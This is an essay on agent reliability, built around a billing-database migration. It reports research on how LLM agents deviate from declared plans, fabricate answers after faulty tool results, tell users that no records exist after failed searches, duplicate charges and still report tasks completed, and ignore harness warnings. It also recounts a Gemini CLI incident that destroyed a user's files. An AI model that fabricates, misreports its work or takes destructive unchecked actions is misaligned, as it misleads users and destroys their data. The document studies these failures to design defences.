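In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow plans they wrote themselves. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B three times on each of four benchmarks. In the main test, the model wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in its prompt. A program then compared the plan with the agent's actions. A run counted as following the plan if every step that the program could check appeared in the planned order, even with extra actions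 in between. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% |
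| WebArena (using websites) | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% |

Our migration plan has six steps, and on three of the four benchmarks, agents followed plans of that length less than a third of the time. Larger models may do better. The measure is also rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71% of them, and the program agreed with them about as well as they did with each other. Some departures from a plan are also improvements on it.

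Writing a plan made little difference. DeepSeek completed 44% of the ALFWorld tasks without a plan and 48% with one, and it fixed 38% of the SWE-bench bugs without a plan and 36% with one. Oota and colleagues then had code control the execution, for example by giving the model one subtask at a time. The best of these methods raised DeepSeek's score on ALFWorld to 92%, but it tried about three plans per task, resetting the simulated home each time, and kept the most promising attempt. A company's billing system can't be reset this way. A method that split the task into a tree of subtasks and ran it once reached 84%. When the model chose the method itself, the score was 72%.

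Even then, the code guaranteed only that the model received the steps in order. With fixed plans on SWE-bench, DeepSeek and Qwen completed about 30% of the planned steps within their budget and finished the whole plan in 1% of tasks. On ALFWorld, the prompt for fixed plans described each subtask as "a HINT, not a rigid script", which the model should ignore if the task needed something else. That freedom is reasonable for household tasks such as finding a mug, but it could also lead a model to delete a table without a backup. Oota and colleagues did not test labels such as "protective", so it is unclear whether agents would respect them. It is safer for code to check the backup when the agent calls the deletion tool, and to refuse the call if the check fails.

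## Recognising that a step has failed

A check before the deletion is only useful if it examines the backup itself. A check that the backup command finished would pass even if the command had written an empty file. A tool's reply is direct evidence that the call returned, but not that the step achieved its effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) separates the response channel, which carries what the agent sees, from the effect channel, which is what happened on the server. Because the two can differ, each step in a plan needs a success test that reads the state of the world without changing it, so that the agent can safely repeat the test.

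Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, apparently lost his files in July 2025 for lack of such a test. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), he asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent didn't detect this and moved the files anyway. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command gives the file the destination's name. Each file therefore got the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.

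This account rests on Gupta's bug report, and the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes it cautiously. It is unclear whether the failed command returned an error. In a message that Slashdot reproduces, the agent wrote that the command "likely failed silently", but this was a guess made afterwards. Checking that the new folder existed before moving anything would have caught the problem either way.

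### Four kinds of failure

A common classification sorts tool failures by whether the tool reports them and whether repeating the call could clear them. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses this classification. The billing migration could produce all four combinations.

| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Signalled** | The copy stops with an error because another program has briefly locked the old table | The backup stops with an error because the disk is full |
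| **Silent** | The connection drops for a moment, and the copy tool skips a batch of records but reports success | The amount column in the new table has no decimal places, so the copy rounds every invoice but reports success |

Only a success test can reveal the failures in the bottom row. For those in the top row, the error message usually shows whether a retry is worthwhile. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found an exception while testing commercial web services. One service returned error code 400, which normally means a faulty request, when requests were only being sent too quickly. The researchers had to repeat each rejected call to tell the two apart, since a faulty request fails every time.

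### Unknown outcomes and half-finished steps

Sometimes the agent cannot tell whether a step has failed. Suppose it sends the command to switch billing to the new database, and the call times out. The billing system may never have received the command, or it may have made the change but its reply was lost. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases.

The agent can check whether the switch happened by reading the address that billing currently uses, but this reading may be out of date. Many systems store several copies of their data and update them one after another, so a read straight after a write can return the old value. The success tests that Mansoor and colleagues propose can therefore return true, false or unknown. If the result is unknown, the agent should wait and test again. Until then, it should not delete the old table, because the switch may not have happened. It should also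 not assume that a timed-out call did nothing, because repeating a payment or chat message that went through would duplicate it.

A step can also stop partway. Suppose the old table has 10,000 records and the copy stops after 6,000. If the copy runs as a single database transaction, the database discards the 6,000 records and the agent is back where it started. Otherwise, the step has changed the new database without achieving its effect, so the agent cannot treat it as a step that never ran. The agent needs to find out which records arrived, and a count is not enough because the missing records could be anywhere in the table.

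Testing only whether something exists is especially risky after a half-finished step. For a task that records an invoice, Mansoor and colleagues require three conditions:

row exists ∧ invoice number is correct ∧ amount is correct

If only the first condition were checked, a row with no amount would pass. Software cannot infer these conditions from the tool call, so someone who knows the task has to supply them, although a model could write a first draft.

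### How agents respond when a tool fails

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied what agents do with faulty results. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, has a real file system, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. It contains 30 multi-step tasks, each with another way to reach the answer if a tool fails.

In each faulted run, one of nine faults occurred on the first call to a chosen tool. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were transient and cleared on half of all retries. The other six faults were persistent: denied permission, a missing login, a missing resource, a script that exits with an error, malformed output and partial output. Four agents completed a total of 2,100 faulted runs. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the final answers with the correct ones. It counted an answer as fabricated if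 the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

The two Llama models date from 2024, so averages across all four agents are worse than they would be for current models. But a high recovery rate did not guarantee a low fabrication rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

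The outcome also depended heavily on the type of fault. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied permission. Another 78.1% of the permission-denied runs ended in an honest failure. In one partial-data run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of the half of the rows it had received, when the correct total was $48,750. The figure for partial data is probably an underestimate, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. Some results had only a single row, for example, so there was nothing to cut.

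Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it and bases its answer on it. Agents fabricated answers less often when they retried more, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that they make up answers after a long series of failed retries. Among runs with persistent faults, agents fabricated in 20.7% of those where they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% of those where they retried it three times or more.

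With partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Kaynar and colleagues infer that the agents had accepted the data, but an agent could also have noticed the problem and gone straight to another source. Better evidence comes from a further experiment, in which they kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after partial data, compared with 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. These rates were 25% and 0% for DeepSeek-V4, and 37% and 33% for the smaller Llama model, which often made up an answer even when told that the data was unavailable.

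*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) supports the same explanation. In its tests, agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply reported the failure.

Telling the agent to be honest therefore only partly solves the problem. In RetryRealistic, an instruction never to fabricate values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no sign that its report is false. Reasoning before each action seems to help more. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, fabrication rose to 25.6% overall and 52% with partial data.

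Another check used code to look for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs and to recalculate sums, counts and averages from the rows the agent had retrieved. If the figures didn't match, the agent could revise its answer once. A stronger model also supervised the run after any visible error and checked that the final answer addressed the right question.

| | No checks | All checks | Without the model's check of the final answer |
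|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all faults | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Fabricated, all faults | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 32.1% | 40.7% |

The code did little about partial data because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. A test can catch that error only with information from outside the reply, such as the expected number of rows.

### Where silent failures come from

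Kaynar and colleagues injected their faults deliberately, but ordinary web services also fail silently. Li and colleagues sent 219 slightly wrong requests to the live services of 27 vendors. One service, which could search for people by company size, expected the range in the form "51,200". A search for vice presidents using that form returned 28,417 people. With "51-200", the service returned the same success status code but ignored the filter and found 160,884, the same number as with no size filter.

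Whether a wrong request produced an error depended on how the service documented its rules. When the machine-readable description listed the permitted values or format, all 111 wrong requests produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 wrong requests failed silently. Almost all the errors came from a validator that checks requests before they reach the vendor. It is run by Monid, a platform with which the researchers are affiliated. A harness could run the same kind of check, but only for rules that a program can read.

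Li and colleagues then gave ordinary search tasks to twelve models. In 94 runs, the last reply from the service was empty because the agent had used a term that the service didn't recognise. Agents tried another term in only 11 of these runs and never found the right one. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such records existed.

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific databases, to find where in the chain such failures arise. An agent's request passes through a wrapper, a small program written for the agent's use, and then the database's programming interface (API). The researchers called a failure silent if the call appeared to succeed but the result was not good enough for the task, with no warning to the agent or user. A language model proposed likely failures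 from the documentation and tested them. Two of the researchers then reviewed 198 test cases covering 15 databases and other tools, and confirmed 91 failures.

Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. One search returned at most 1,000 results from a database with more than 61,000 entries. A wrapper for a database of microbial genomes left out the quality scores that the API had supplied. Agents also misread some results, but much less often. In most of the confirmed cases, the information was missing before the reply reached the agent, so a more careful reading would not have recovered it.

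The 91 failures in 198 cases cannot be read as a 46% failure rate for tool calls in general, because Singh and colleagues looked for cases where the documentation already suggested a problem. They also counted it as a failure when a database offers a feature on its website but not through its API, which is a broader definition than a call returning the wrong result.

### Success tests for the first three steps

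For the billing migration, suitable tests for the backup, the copy and the check could look like this.

| Step | Weak test | Better test | What the better test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | A backup file exists | A restored copy of the backup contains 10,000 records | Wrong amounts; a backup stored on the same disk as the old table |
| 2. Copy | The new table contains records | The new table has the same 10,000 invoice numbers as the old one, each exactly once | Wrong or missing amounts |
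| 3. Check | The check reported no differences | The check compared 10,000 pairs of records and found an error planted in a scratch copy | Errors in fields that it does not compare |

The agent should get the figure of 10,000 by counting the records in the old table. If the copy tool stops early and reports "6,000 of 6,000 records copied", a test based on that report will pass even though 4,000 records are missing.

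The better test for the backup, which resembles Grigorev's nightly one, detects an empty or unreadable backup but would miss one with the right number of records and the wrong amounts. Because this backup is the last protection before the deletion, comparing every field of the restored records with the old table is worthwhile, and it takes little time for 10,000 records.

Comparing invoice numbers is a better test of the copy than comparing record counts. If the tool copied one invoice twice and left out another, both tables would still have 10,000 records. Comparing invoice numbers would not detect rounded amounts, but step 3 checks for those.

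The check needs more care because "the check failed" can mean two things. The check may have worked and found 40 wrong amounts, which means the copy failed. Or the check itself may have failed because it couldn't connect to the new database, which leaves the state of the copy unknown. An agent that records both as "step 3 failed" could repeat the check when it should repair the copy.

A check can also pass without testing anything. If the agent connects to the new database for both sides of the comparison, it will find no differences. In SQL, comparing a value with an empty field gives neither true nor false, so a simple search for records whose amounts differ skips every record whose amount disappeared during the copy. Planting a wrong amount in a scratch copy would expose the first mistake, but exposing the second requires planting an empty one. A check that converts records with the same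 code as the copy can also repeat the copy's errors.

### When the test itself is wrong or ignored

A success test is usually a tool call too, so it can fail silently. Suppose the agent asks an API how many unpaid invoices the new database holds, but misspells the name of the filter. The API may ignore the filter and return the number of all invoices. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found silent faults of this general kind in 11 of 15 public research APIs. Their system, SilentGuard, has the harness send additional queries to see whether the counts add up. For the invoices, the condition would be:

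N(unpaid) + N(not unpaid) = N(all)

If the API ignores the filter in both queries, the left side comes to 20,000 and the right side to 10,000. The condition also fails if some invoices have no payment status, although nothing is wrong with the API. It misses errors that affect both queries consistently, so the numbers still add up if the API counts every overdue invoice as paid.

Even a correct test helps little if the agent ignores the result. Dip and colleagues asked agents to count the records in a catalogue that met certain conditions, and made the API return wrong counts. They compared using no test, having the harness warn the agent when a count failed the test, and having it withhold the failed count. The table shows how often the agents reported a wrong count when there was a fault.

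| Model | No test | Warning | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven open models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 1.4% |

Only GPT-5.6 Sol responded much to the warnings. Withholding the count worked for every model, but mainly because the agents then reported that they could not determine the answer. Among the open models, the share of correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. SilentGuard also performed worse on six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing it. When the harness was run without a model, SilentGuard reduced wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining errors came from faults that its test could not detect.

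In the migration, a warning that 40 amounts don't match might not stop the agent either, so the harness should block both the switch and the deletion until the check passes. A false alarm would then delay the migration, but the old records would still be there.

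## Retrying the failed step

The simplest response to a failure is to make the same call again. This makes sense when the failure may be transient, a second call can do no harm, and there is enough time and money left for it. If another program has briefly locked the old billing table, all three conditions usually hold, and the agent should retry the copy. If the disk is full, repeating the backup is pointless until somebody frees space. If a payment times out, a retry might work, but it could charge the customer twice, because the first payment may have gone through.

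### Calls that can safely run twice

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting billing's database address is idempotent, but adding a record to a table is not. In a draft internet standard, Jena counts web requests that read, replace or delete something as idempotent, but not the POST requests that typically create something.

In the billing migration, a second run of each step would have these effects.

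| Step | Effect of a second run | What makes a retry safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | May overwrite a good backup with a broken one | A new file name for each attempt |
| 2. Copy | Inserts records that had already arrived | Storing each record under its invoice number and replacing any earlier version |
| 3. Check | None, because it only reads | Nothing more |
| 4. Switch | Sets the same address again | Confirming that nobody has changed the address since |
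| 5. Delete | Returns an error because the table is gone | Checking first whether the table exists |
| 6. Post summary | Posts the message twice | A request identifier, or looking in the chat first |

Even an idempotent call can do harm if something else happens between the two attempts. For example, if an engineer has pointed billing back to the old database since the first attempt at the switch, a retry would undo that decision.

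### A payment charged twice

Suppose an agent charges a customer $200 and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the charge went through and the agent sends it again, the customer pays $400. The usual remedy is a request identifier, also called an idempotency key. *Idempotent requests*, from the payment company Stripe, describes a version in which the client generates a unique string and sends it with the charge. Stripe saves its first response under that string. If the same string arrives again, Stripe returns the saved response without charging the card again. If the amount or another parameter has changed, it returns an error.

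Stripe's *Advanced error handling* describes the limits of this protection in version 1 of its API. Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and a request that reuses a deleted key can charge the card again. A client that still has no result by then should stop retrying and look up the charge. It should not try a new key, because that could start a second payment. Stripe also saves general server errors (code 500), so a retry with the same key returns the same error even if the charge went through.

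*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry after a timeout as justified only when a valid key guarantees that the repeat has no second effect, or when the evidence shows that the original attempt ended without any effect and cannot take effect later. A lookup that finds no charge may establish neither condition. The table shows how many charges result from each response.

| Response to the timeout | The charge never ran | It is still running | It ran, but the lookup is out of date |
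|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with no key or a new one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action by retrying it. Nine models did tasks such as billing customers and sending emails in simulated services, while the test software kept a hidden record of every effect. When a request had run but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether it had taken effect before sending it again. When the request didn't take effect until 90 seconds after it was sent, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked too early, found nothing, and sent it again. In these delayed cases, the rate was 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

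An unreliable lookup for checking whether a write went through can be worse than none. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the affected writes when they could check, compared with 13% when they couldn't and usually asked a human operator. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. A request may have been lost, or it may be delayed and run later. Until it runs, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that eventually completes the task when the request was lost must send it again. If the delay is long enough, the agent will also resend a request that was only delayed, creating a duplicate.

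Waiting helps only if the longest possible delay is known. With the fixed 90-second delay, 99% of runs had no duplicates or omissions when the harness waited two minutes before checking. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% of runs had none with an hour's wait, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every write accepted a key and the harness attached the keys, 94% of runs had none, and the average run took a minute and a half.

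Models use keys readily but not always correctly. When Li made keys available for every write, agents attached them in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". Liu, Liu and Lu found that the wording of a prompt can also mislead a model. They showed GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and an invalid one. Luna retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 cases when the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

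It is therefore safer for the harness to manage the keys. It can generate a key for each step, save it before the first call and attach it to every attempt. If the agent passes the step to another agent, AWS advises passing on the key or one derived from it. A saved record also helps if the harness crashes. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that after a restart, any call without a confirmed outcome should stay marked as unknown. The system may ask the service for a receipt, if the service offers one, but it must not simply resend the call.

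### How workflow engines specify retries

Workflow engines keep retry rules separate from the step's own code. A rule usually fixes the number of attempts, the wait before the first retry, how quickly the waits grow, and which errors to exclude. Growing waits are called backoff, and they give a struggling service time to recover. If the first wait is d seconds and each wait is b times the previous one, the wait before retry number k is

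min(d × bᵏ⁻¹, longest permitted wait)

The table compares the example in Conductor's *Failure semantics for AI agents* with the defaults in AWS's *Handling errors in Step Functions workflows* and in the retry policy of Temporal, another workflow engine.

| Setting | Conductor (example) | Step Functions (default) | Temporal (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of retries | 3 | 3 | Unlimited |
| Waits | 5, 10 and 20 seconds | 1, 2 and 4 seconds | 1, 2, 4 seconds and so on |
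| Longest wait | Not set | No limit | 100 seconds |
| When retries run out | Runs a failure workflow if there is one; otherwise the workflow fails | Goes to a fallback step if there is one; otherwise the workflow fails | Returns an error |

The Step Functions defaults apply only if the developer adds a retry rule; otherwise, the first error ends the whole workflow. They allow only seven seconds of waiting, which may be too little for a locked table. Temporal's default, by contrast, would repeat a backup to a full disk every 100 seconds until somebody noticed. Temporal recommends limiting the total time in most cases, and its *Error Handling & Retry Patterns* suggests a fixed number of attempts when each one costs money.

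Step Functions can also randomise the wait before each retry, which is called jitter. Without jitter, a hundred agents that lost their connection at the same moment would all retry together.

Choosing which errors not to retry matters as much as limiting the number of attempts. In Temporal, a developer can mark an error such as an invalid card number as non-retryable. Step Functions can apply different limits to different errors, and one of AWS's examples retries everything except timeouts. That rule is still unsafe for a payment without an idempotency key, because a general server error, like a timeout, leaves the outcome unknown. For steps such as card charges, AWS recommends its at-most-once setting, but this applies to each attempt separately, so the developer must also turn off retries.

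Conductor guarantees that a task runs at least once, so it may run more than once. For example, a worker program may send an email and then crash before reporting success. Once the task times out, another worker sends the email again. Conductor recommends using either the task's ID or a correlation ID as an idempotency key, but it also describes the task ID as unique to each attempt. The correlation ID is the better choice if it stays the same across retries, because a key that changes with every attempt cannot link a retry to the original call.

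A retry can also repeat the wrong step. If a language model returns a plan with a missing field, Conductor counts the model call as successful because the model replied. The next task fails, and each retry gives it the same faulty plan. Conductor therefore suggests checking the model's output straight away and calling the model again if necessary. Retries normally don't rerun completed tasks, but when Conductor retries a failed agent loop, the loop starts again from the first round, so every tool used in it should be safe to call twice.

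### How many retries are worthwhile

The right number of retries depends on how likely the next one is to work. Suppose a transient fault clears with probability 0.5 on each try, independently of earlier tries. The chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is then

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

or 87.5%. The agent often doesn't know whether the fault is transient, however. If 20% of faults are persistent, three tries succeed in only 0.8 × 0.875 = 70% of cases.

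Each failed try is also evidence that the fault is persistent. A persistent fault always survives three tries, while a transient one does so with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the fault is persistent after three failed tries is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125) = 2/3

The next try can succeed only if the fault is transient, so its chance of success is 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6.

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the fault is persistent | Chance that the next retry works |
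|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% |

To decide when to stop, compare a retry with the best alternative. Let c be the cost of one retry, F the cost of the alternative, and s the chance that the next retry works. Turning to the alternative now costs F. Retrying once more and then turning to the alternative if necessary costs c + (1 − s)F on average. The retry is therefore worthwhile if

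c + (1 − s)F < F, which simplifies to s > c/F

Because s falls after every failure, the agent can stop the first time this condition fails. No later retry would be worthwhile either.

Suppose the copy has failed, each retry takes one minute, and restoring the backup into the new database takes five minutes. Then c/F is 20%, so the agent should retry up to three times and restore the backup if every retry fails. If restoring took two minutes, c/F would be 50% and the agent should not retry.

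The starting estimate should depend on the error message. If only 2% of lock errors are persistent, the same rule allows seven retries of the copy. If 95% of disk-full errors are persistent, the first retry has a 2.5% chance of working, so the agent should free space or use another disk instead of retrying. These percentages are illustrative, but an operator could estimate real ones from logs.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. Three calls within a second of each other during a ten-minute outage provide little more information than one. Spacing the calls out makes each one more informative, but the extra waiting raises c.

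The harness should check safety as a separate condition before applying the stopping rule, rather than including the possible harm from a duplicate in c. If c included that harm, a large enough F could justify charging a customer twice, just as penalty weights could justify deleting the table without a backup.

### How often models retry

A retry limit has no effect if the model gives up after the first error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters responded to transient errors, errors that called for a corrected value, and errors the agent could not fix, such as a denied permission. When a transient error appeared in the tool's reply, as it usually does, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. These models had 7 to 35 billion parameters.

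Woo and colleagues then compared ways of presenting the error to the model: leaving it in the tool's reply, adding a sentence of advice to that reply, and moving both the error and the advice into a user-role message. In some versions they also deleted the failed call from the conversation. For transient errors, the advice was that "retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

Moving the error into a user message made the five reluctant models choose the right action almost every time after transient and correctable errors. But deleting the failed call made the Llama models keep calling tools when they should have stopped. With the ordinary reply, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases after errors it could not fix. This fell to 2% when the failed call was deleted and the note was added to the earlier user message, but rose to 100% when the failed call was kept and the note was added as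 a new user message. For the other models, the two versions worked about equally well on average.

The researchers built the last version into an inference engine, the software that runs the model, and had it recognise errors from their wording. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with tool failures, the success rate on signalled errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from transient errors. Success did not measurably improve on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet.

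The engine gave the correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's signalled errors. A comparison program with access to the type of each injected fault scored 16.8 and 18.5 points higher, even though it left its advice in the tool's reply. Having tools report whether an error is transient could therefore help more than placing the advice better.

Woo and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results don't show whether larger closed models also retry too rarely or would benefit from advice that a retry should succeed. Li's experiment, which included such models, suggests they may not need it. When a request had never run, the strongest models completed the task in at least 98% of runs. Their main problem was repeating requests that were still running, and the advice could make this worse. Woo and colleagues did not measure side effects and recommend giving the advice only for calls that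 are safe to repeat.

### Retries built into agent frameworks

Woo and colleagues describe several agent frameworks that already handle failed calls. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and asks the model to reflect on the error. LangChain has separate components for handling tool errors and for retrying tools. OpenAI's Agents SDK turns an error into a message for the model, and Claude Code lets developers add information after a failed call. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these features.

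Li tested a simpler handler, modelled on common default settings, that retried requests up to three times after timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors without telling the model. The share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Whenever a reply was lost, the handler created a duplicate before the model could check. A more cautious handler retried only when the error was a rate limit or a temporarily unavailable service. In Li's tests, these errors always meant that the request had not run, and this handler caused no noticeable increase in duplicates.

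Hidden retries also multiply the number of calls. If the harness tries each tool call up to four times, and the model requests the call four times, the service may receive 16 requests. The harness should therefore enforce one limit per step that covers both its own retries and the model's, and tell the model the total number of attempts so far.

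## Reaching the goal by another route

When retrying is no longer worthwhile, the agent can look for another action that achieves the same goal. To find one, it needs to know the goal, which the parent task gives in a hierarchical plan. For example, if the copy step is part of a task called "fill the new database" and the copy tool fails, the agent can use any other action that puts the records there, such as restoring the backup.

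In a hierarchical task network (HTN), the agent may not have to invent a substitute, because the library can hold another method for the same task. The formal model in *Addendum to "HTN Acting"* (de Silva, 2018) keeps a set of untried methods for every task the agent has begun, and replaces a blocked task with one of them.

In De Silva's example, a Mars rover has to send soil data to its lander and, if possible, deliver the soil sample too. It can drive to the lander and hand over both. If its battery is low, it can transmit the data by radio instead, but the sample stays on board, and the rover may later discard it to make room for others. A substitute can therefore complete the parent task and still be worse than the original. If the user cares about extra results like the sample, the plan has to list them.

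### How the Refinement Acting Engine tries another method

The Refinement Acting Engine (RAE), which Patra and colleagues use as the acting part of their system, chooses among methods while carrying out a task. It keeps a stack for each task it receives. Each entry holds a task, the method in use, the current line of that method, and the methods that have already failed for that task. When a method reaches a subtask, RAE adds a new entry to the top of the stack.

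If an action fails, a procedure called Retry takes over. Despite its name, it does not repeat the failed call.

1. It removes the top entry from the stack and adds that entry's method to the set of tried methods.
2. It observes the current state of the world.
3. It looks for an untried method for the same task that is applicable in this state.
4. If it finds one, it puts the task back on the stack with the new method, which starts from its first line.
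5. If it finds none, it moves up a level and applies the same procedure to the parent task, whose own method now counts as failed.
6. If there is no parent task left, the whole task has failed.

In step 3, RAE can take the first applicable method in the order the author set. It can also call a planner to simulate the candidates and recommend the one with the best expected cost or chance of success.

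Suppose the library for the billing migration has two methods for filling the new database, either copying the old table or restoring the backup. It also has two methods for the whole changeover. One treats filling, checking and switching as separate tasks, and the other uses a migration service from the database provider. If every attempt fails, Retry proceeds as follows.

| What happens | Task | Method marked as tried | Next method |
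|---|---|---|---|
| The copy fails | Fill the new database | Copy the old table | Restore the backup |
| The restore fails | Fill the new database | Restore the backup | None, so Retry moves up |
| | Change over | Fill, check and switch separately | Migration service |
| The service fails | Change over | Migration service | None, so Retry moves up |
| | Move billing to the new database | The six-step plan | None, so the task fails |

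The old table survives all of this. The six-step plan deletes it only after the changeover, which never succeeded.

RAE marks a method as tried only for the values it used. "Back up to a disk" and "back up to cloud storage" can be one method with two destinations, so if the disk is full, RAE can still try the method with cloud storage.

### Why this is not backtracking

A planner that reaches a dead end can backtrack to an earlier choice and pick another of the options it found there, which is safe because it has only simulated its actions. An agent's actions have already changed the world, so some of its earlier options may be gone and new ones may have appeared. Retry therefore recomputes which methods are applicable.

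Suppose the copy stopped after 6,000 of the 10,000 records, and restoring the backup requires an empty database. The restore was possible before the copy started, and a backtracking program would choose it now. Retry would rule out the restore because its precondition no longer holds. It could instead choose a method that adds only the missing records, which made no sense while the database was empty. In de Silva's example, the rover starts with enough battery to drive, so the radio method does not apply. If the rover processes some images first, the battery runs too low for driving, and the radio method becomes available.

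For the same reason, a method that failed once may work later. Patra and colleagues acknowledge this, but their Retry never tries a method again while working on the same task. *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) adds a retry count, so that RAE discards a method only after several failures. In one trial, a robot collecting objects from tables in a laboratory failed three times to reach one table, went to another, and later returned to the first and collected its objects.

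Lima and colleagues also changed how the planner scores a simulated run that fails partway. Such a run used to score zero, so moving three objects and then failing scored the same as moving none. The run now gets credit for what the robot delivered before the failure. A similar change would suit the migration, where having billing on the new database with the old table still in place is worth much more than nothing.

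The robot ran each failure scenario only once, so these trials are demonstrations. In one, the camera did not recognise a mustard container, no action reported a failure, and RAE carried on as if the object did not exist. Retry can respond only to detected failures, and Lima and colleagues had to write a success test for every low-level routine on the robot.

### Three definitions of a repair

RAE changes its method when something fails. Plan-repair algorithms instead revise the rest of a complete plan, often before the next action has failed. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) examines three of these algorithms and finds that they define repair differently.

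| Algorithm | What counts as a repair | How it finds one |
|---|---|---|
| SHOPFixer | New steps for the affected tasks, such that the rest of the plan can run from the current state and every method's own preconditions hold | Traces causal links to the first action or method that can no longer run, then replans from a task above it |
| IPyHOPPER | The same, except that for the rest of the plan only the actions' preconditions have to hold | Replans the task directly above the failed action, moves up if that fails, and simulates the rest of the plan |
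| Rewrite | A complete plan for the original tasks that begins with exactly the actions already executed | Writes the unexpected event into a new planning problem and solves it from the beginning |

Zaidins and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task T that expands to the actions a, b and c. The agent has carried out a and b when it turns out that c cannot run. The library has a second method for T, which consists of a′, b′ and c′. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER try the task again with this method, so the full sequence of actions becomes

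a, b, a′, b′, c′

Rewrite rejects this sequence because neither method for T produces those five actions. Under Rewrite, the agent would not have performed T.

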